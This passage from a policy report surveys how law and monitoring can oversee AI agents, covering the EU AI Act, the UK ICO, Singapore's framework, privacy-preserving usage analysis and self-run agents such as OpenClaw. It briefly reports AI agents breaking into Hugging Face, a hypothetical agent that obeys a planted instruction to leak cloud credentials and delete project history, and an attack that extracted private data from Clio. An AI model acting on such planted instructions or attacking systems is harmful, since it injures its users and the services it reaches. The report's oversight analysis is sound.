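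Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's unreleased model, but some ran on one that was already on the market. The exemption looks harder to claim for the agents on the released model. If the Commission can act only on those agents, the law will not have covered most of the incident. The threat of a recall would also have little effect if the model had never been on sale.

The companies have promised more than the undisputed part of the law requires. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which commits them to reassess risks after a serious incident and to report cyber incidents. Harshvardhan Pandit, of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, suggests that regulators check whether the signatories are following the code. He also suggests that regulators spell out the precautions they could demand, such as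 cutting off internet access until a developer has fixed a safety problem.

### Britain asks questions under an older law

In January 2026 the UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published an assessment of the implications of AI agents for data protection law, which applies to any organisation that handles personal information, whether or not it uses AI. According to JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*, organisations remain responsible for what their agents do with personal data, and can control which actions an agent may take and what information it can access. The assessment is not formal guidance, but the duties it describes are binding.

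On 8 October, the ICO announced that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and uses of agents. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, reports that Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said agents' autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance". Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, notes that the enquiries are not penalties and that nobody has been found in breach.

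The ICO also opened a six-week call for evidence on how organisations control their agents, which closed on 20 November (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). The answers will inform guidance and a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Breaking such a code does not in itself make an organisation liable, but courts must take the code into account.

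### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore has gone further than the EU or Britain in writing advice specifically for agents, but has not made it compulsory. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework asks organisations to:

- choose suitable tasks for agents, and limit their autonomy and their access to tools and data
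- make named people accountable, and decide in advance which steps need human approval
- test agents before release, introduce them gradually and monitor them in use
- tell users what an agent can do, and train the people who work with it

This advice would cover the purchasing agent, although the AI Act's rules on logs and oversight do not. The software company would not break the law merely by ignoring the framework. Companies are most likely to follow good advice when their customers ask for it, but the index suggests that customers often lack the information to check whether a company has done so.

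### Rules in the United States and China

Several American state laws apply to agents, though they weren't written for them. Besides its law against blaming an AI's autonomy, California has an older one that forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The older law applies only when someone intends to deceive, so it is narrower than the EU's disclosure rule.

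California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Loss of control of a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or injury. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would therefore not need to be reported as a loss of control, although it might qualify under another part of the definition.

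China's rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. They require labels that people can see or hear, as well as hidden labels in a file's data. The rules would cover a product review written by an agent but not a payment it makes, because a payment is not content in this sense. Staufer and colleagues found a published safety framework for only one of the five agents from companies incorporated in China, though they caution that the others may have practices they don't document publicly.

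### Is existing law enough?

The Commission says it has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, also thinks the legal powers are sufficient, but wants the AI Office to have more money, expertise and political support. The ICO's approach is based on the idea that an organisation keeps its duties when it hands a task to software. Neely agrees and advises companies to name somebody accountable for every agent without waiting for new rules.

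Some doubt that these powers will prevent the next incident. Pandit notes that a developer can respond to a restriction by shutting down one model and using another. Risto Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, says requests for information are a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act. Even the ICO admits that current ways of training models make it hard to comply with UK data protection law, and it has raised the problem with the government. The British government's *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data-intensive technologies* warns that new technology may test how existing rules work in practice.

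The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It could entitle a person to compensation if a faulty agent destroys their data. But Gori points out that a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will, which raises the question of how much the manufacturer must have done to contain it. The directive also compensates only individuals, so the firm that lost €1,840 would have to rely on its contract with the software company or on general law.

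To win such a case, the firm would need to show what the agent had read and why it paid the wrong account. Existing law for ordinary agents is weakest at securing this evidence. Courts can assign responsibility for a harm once they know what happened, but the AI Act would not require the software company to keep a copy of the page, or the agent to identify itself to the bank. Lawmakers could close this gap without a new law for agents by requiring identification and a basic log whenever an agent makes a payment. They would first need a common standard for the identifiers, and the leading candidates are still drafts.

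## Who should hold the information, and what of agents that users run themselves?

A log of every payment would help the firm find out where its €1,840 went, but it would also show what the firm buys, from whom and at what price. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents take over much of what people do, information about the agents may amount to information about their users.

Flanagan illustrates this with a flight search. Knowing that someone visited several airline websites reveals fairly little, but the instructions they gave their agent might reveal a medical condition, a spending limit, and a job interview they are hiding from their employer. No one involved in the booking necessarily needs all of that information.

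Flanagan is particularly worried that identifiers will let different services link one person's activities. Suppose a pharmacy, a landlord and an airline all receive the same agent identifier. Anyone who combined their records could connect an illness, a move and a trip, even if the identifier contained no name. Using a separate identifier for each service would make this harder, but the company that issued the identifiers could still link them.

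Agents may also be easier to watch than people, because one deployer can see activity that would otherwise be spread across dozens of businesses. Records of an agent's activity can also expose people who never chose to use one. For example, an agent that reads a user's inbox handles messages from everyone who has written to that user.

### Who gets to see how much?

Chan and colleagues propose limiting both the detail (*granularity*) and the number (*quantity*) of records that can be accessed. Records could be combined into totals (aggregated), stripped of names (de-identified), or left showing who the user is (identifiable). A regulator or researcher might get all of the records, only those that match an approved search, or only specified records after giving a compelling reason.

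Access should be the minimum that a legitimate purpose requires, which differs from case to case:

| Purpose | Granularity | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether hiring agents at many firms reject one group too often | Aggregated | Totals from all the firms |
| Study how planted notices mislead agents | De-identified | Runs that match an approved search |
| Find out why one firm's payment went astray | Identifiable | One log, on request |

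An independent adjudicator could decide whether to release identifiable records. Finance offers a precedent for going further where the stakes are high. The US derivatives regulator collects identifying information about traders above a certain size so it can add up each trader's activity across accounts and brokers.

De-identified records, the middle level, are the least dependable. Even without a name, the flight request would contain a medical condition, a route and the date of an interview, which might be enough for an employer to recognise the person.

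As with agent cards, Chan and colleagues want the amount of information collected to depend on the risk of the agent's work. This is sensible, since collecting less leaves less to steal or misuse. But risk can be hard to judge in advance. Reordering office supplies, for example, would have seemed low-risk until the money went astray.

They also suggest a *data trust*, in which users or their accountable representatives decide how others may use the data. A trust for firms that use purchasing agents could let a fraud investigator search the logs for a suspicious account number, but could refuse access to a marketing company. The proposal is only a sketch, and leaves open who would pay for the trust and who would choose its representatives. If the deployer kept its own copy of the logs, the trust would control only what outsiders could see.

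### Studying use without reading the conversations

Anthropic has built a system called Clio that summarises how people use its models without requiring staff to read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model notes the topic and other features of each conversation, under instructions to leave out private information.
2. Software groups conversations with similar topics.
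3. It discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again leaving out private information.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
6. The software arranges the groups from broad to narrow, and analysts browse the result.

When the team audited a run on 5,000 conversations, it found no private information in the final groups. On almost 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio also helped Anthropic find and ban a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, a pattern hard to see in any single conversation.

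The published results leave out business customers and everyone who connects their own software to Claude, so they miss much of the work that companies give to agents. The privacy protection also has no mathematical guarantee. Three of its four layers depend on a model following an instruction or detecting a private detail. The other layer is a minimum group size, and one person with many accounts could fill a group with invented conversations.

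*CLIOPATRA* (2026) tested these layers with an attack that recovered private information from 39% of the targeted chats. The models' notes had included ages, symptoms and diseases despite the instructions. In some configurations, a simple search for patterns in Clio's output identified the disease of up to 71% of the targets, about twice as many as an attacker could identify without that output. An audit of ordinary conversations cannot rule out this kind of leak, because it does not test deliberate attacks.

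### A guarantee for each record

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one record can affect a published result. For every set of possible results *S*:

P(result in *S*, with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result in *S*, without it) + δ

The same must hold with the two cases swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure. If ε is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.105, so, leaving δ aside, one record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely.

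A common way to do this for a count is to add random noise, which at ε = 0.1 would typically shift the total by about ten. A count of 5,000 medical flight searches would still be useful, but a count of one would be hard to tell from zero. *Urania* (2025) applies the idea to summaries of conversations by publishing only keywords that several conversations share.

Google has gone further and put such a system into use. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe a method that also keeps the raw records from the company's own staff:

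1. A user's device encrypts a record and attaches a list of the processing steps it permits.
2. A key service releases the decryption key only to programs on that list. The service and the programs run in a *trusted execution environment*, hardware that keeps its memory encrypted and can prove which program it is running.
3. Inside that hardware, a language model can turn each record into a structured summary, such as a category.
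4. Another program combines the summaries and adds noise, and Google's analysts receive only the totals.

Google publishes the code and records the approved programs in a public log, so outsiders can check the process without Google's cooperation. But the system does not yet stop leaks through clues such as the length of an encrypted record, and it relies on the chip's maker not conspiring with Google.

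The guarantee also covers each upload separately, rather than everything a person uploads. If ε were 0.1 and one person contributed 100 uploads to the same result, the factor would grow from 1.105 to e^10, or about 22,000, which is hardly a limit. This matters for agents because one user's agent may produce many records a day.

Methods like these would work for the hiring agent, whose bias shows up in totals, but they cannot explain the misdirected payment, because that requires someone to read one particular log.

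### Does visibility help those who already have power?

Chan and colleagues warn that governments or deployers could use visibility for unjustified surveillance. Visibility could also strengthen the largest deployers. If banks and shops accepted only agents from certified companies, people would have to use those companies' agents, even if the companies logged far too much or supported the user's language poorly. The companies might also gain influence over the rules, and a fault at one of them would affect more people.

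However, deployers already have much of the information, and if they share none of it, only they know what agents do. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages companies from releasing usage data, even when doing so would serve the public.

That reply works well for information that deployers already have. It justifies publishing totals and opening particular logs to investigators, both of which reduce the deployers' advantage. It does not justify giving a government routine access to identifiable logs. Measures that create new information, such as a link between every agent and its user's legal identity, need a separate justification.

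### Linking what different bodies know

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, argue that governments should connect three kinds of information:

- how companies build models into products, including how much each industry and region uses them
- how people use those products, including the purpose of a request and how far the AI uses tools
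- incidents and wider effects on society

For example, usage figures might show that many employers screen CVs with the same few systems. Discrimination complaints against separate employers would then look like possible signs of a common fault in those systems. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly connects population-wide data with reports from individual doctors, and can add a warning to a drug or take it off the market.

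Stein and colleagues recommend starting with a few specific figures and learning which ones are useful. Britain's statistics office already receives aggregated data from payment companies, and this arrangement could be a model. Stein and colleagues also warn that usage figures can reveal business opportunities to competitors, details of incidents can help attackers, and monitoring paid for by industry can be poor.

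Since 2024, lawmakers have made more visible progress on the reporting of incidents than of usage. The EU and California now require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, though OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident. Much of the published information on how people use agents still comes from surveys and companies' own studies. Linking companies' records could help identify attackers. In the Hugging Face attack, the two companies identified them only by comparing their records.

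Stein and colleagues note that better cooperation would still leave a gap, because when individuals and small firms run downloadable models on their own hardware, there is no large host from which to collect figures.

### Agents without a company in the middle

OpenClaw, the program behind the agents in Shapira and colleagues' live tests, is the best-known agent that people run themselves. Its central program, the *gateway*, runs on the user's computer and passes messages from services such as WhatsApp to a language model (*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, 2026).

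How much a model company can oversee an agent depends on where the model runs. If the user pays a company such as Anthropic for access to a model, the company still receives the text and can cut the agent off. According to the anonymous *OpenClaw / Claude Subscriber Research Brief*, Anthropic stopped letting people use their Claude subscriptions with tools like OpenClaw in April 2026, and made them pay by use. But a user can switch to another company, or divide the work among several so that none sees the whole task. If the user downloads a model and runs it at home, no model company sees any of the text.

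Users who run an agent themselves can therefore protect their privacy from a provider, but doing so creates other risks. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) points out that privacy then depends largely on the user's choices about settings, plugins and isolation. The same computer may hold the agent's memory, the user's files and the passwords to several accounts.

The records are also less secure. *Clawed and Dangerous*, by Chen and colleagues, describes a hypothetical developer whose OpenClaw agent reads a planted instruction, leaks the developer's cloud credentials and deletes a project's history. The log shows only ordinary-looking steps, and no outside company has a more complete record.

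### How many people use them?

Nobody has a register of self-run agents, so the available figures measure different things:

- *Interest.* By May 2026, over 360,000 people had starred OpenClaw on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). This made it the site's sixth most-starred project. A star is a bookmark and does not show that anyone uses the program.
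- *Downloads.* These peaked at 4.7 million a week, according to Summify's *Peter Steinberger*, an automated summary of a talk by OpenClaw's creator. The same person or an automated system can download the program many times.
- *Users.* The anonymous brief gives 3.2 million a month in spring 2026, but this is a third party's estimate.
- *Copies reachable from the internet.* *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of about 500,000 in late March 2026, of which more than 15,000 had flaws that would let an attacker run commands. Sabin (2026), in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*, reports a count of more than 54,000 exposed control panels by the security company Censys.

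The two internet counts may have measured different things, so they probably do not mean that use fell by nine-tenths. But Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, writes that interest was well below its March peak by the end of August. OpenClaw has plausibly had at least hundreds of thousands of users, and perhaps several million.

By March 2026, people had also downloaded the coding agent Cline more than two million times and installed another, Aider, 5.7 million times, according to Chen and colleagues. None of these figures shows how many agents run on downloaded models, and those agents are the least visible to outsiders.

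### Who else could oversee them?

To find agents that bypass deployers, Chan and colleagues suggest looking to the companies that supply computing power and to the tools and services that agents need. Model companies can also see some of these agents, as can researchers who scan the internet.

| Possible overseer | What it could see | What it would miss | Who would bear the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
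| Compute provider | Large deployments on its machines | Small deployments, and agents on users' own hardware | All its customers, including those without agents |
| Tool or service provider | Requests to its own service | The rest of the task, and agents that pass as people | Users who must prove something to get in |
| Model company | Text sent to and from its model | Downloaded models, and work done with rival models | Customers who want confidentiality |
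| Internet scanner | Copies that anyone can reach online | Copies behind a properly set up firewall | Few people, since it sees little private data |

A *compute provider* that noticed a large deployment of agents could ask the customer for proof of visibility measures. This might work for someone running thousands of copies of a downloaded model on rented machines. It would do little about a typical OpenClaw user, whose computer runs only the gateway while a model company does the heavy computing.

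High resource use also doesn't reveal what the agents are for. Agents that answer customers' questions and agents that run scams could look alike unless the provider examined their content. A few companies dominate the market for computing power, so Chan and colleagues warn that monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. If a provider had poor security, attackers could also get the information it collected.

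A *tool provider* has the advantage that agents need its service no matter who runs them. A bank could refuse payments from agents without an identifier, but an agent could still use the bank's ordinary website and imitate a person. The bank might respond by making everybody prove they are human, which would be hardest on people like those Flanagan mentions, who use an agent because a disability makes websites difficult to navigate.

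A tool provider also has to verify that a visitor is who it claims to be. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Are Posing as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek* describes automated scanners that pretend to be those companies' web crawlers. The scanners request files that often expose passwords and keys on badly configured websites. A website that let in every visitor calling itself OpenAI would let in these scanners too.

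*Internet scanning* works without anyone's cooperation. Shadowserver Foundation's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (November 2026) announced daily scans for exposed copies of 15 programs that let AI agents find and attack vulnerable systems. These scans are good at finding careless operators, but criminals can avoid detection by taking precautions.

### Keeping the burden small

Chan and colleagues suggest several ways to keep these measures from pushing everyone towards a few large deployers. Services could require identifiers only for dangerous work, such as using scientific platforms that handle pathogens. Regulations could start with businesses above a certain size and leave personal use alone. Courts could consider a user's visibility measures when deciding liability, so that people without these measures could still use services.

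Free identifiers would help too. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit, automatically issues free security certificates to websites, which greatly increased the use of encrypted connections. A similar body could certify agents that people run themselves. It would reach users willing to cooperate, but a fraudster could decline a certificate or obtain one for an agent that looked harmless.

The people who maintain the software can also make oversight easier. Franzen reports that OpenClaw 2.0 added approval controls, auditing, and role-based permissions. OpenClaw's creator joined OpenAI in February 2026, and the company said a foundation would take over the project with OpenAI's support (quoted in Mijares Torres (2026), *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). Records that stay on the owner's computer avoid most of the surveillance problem. They are useful to a firm that wants to supervise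 its own agent, but much less useful to people the agent harms, who depend on the owner to keep the records and hand them over.

Some harms can be reduced without identifying the agent. If the bank held payments to new accounts for a day, the delay would apply equally to payments made by an employee, a hosted agent or an agent run at home, and the bank would learn nothing new about its customers.

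The biased hiring agent has no such checkpoint, because it can reject an applicant without using an outside service. If an employer ran the agent on its own computers, the employer might hold the only records. The duty to keep them and show them to a regulator would then have to fall on the employer, as the deployer.
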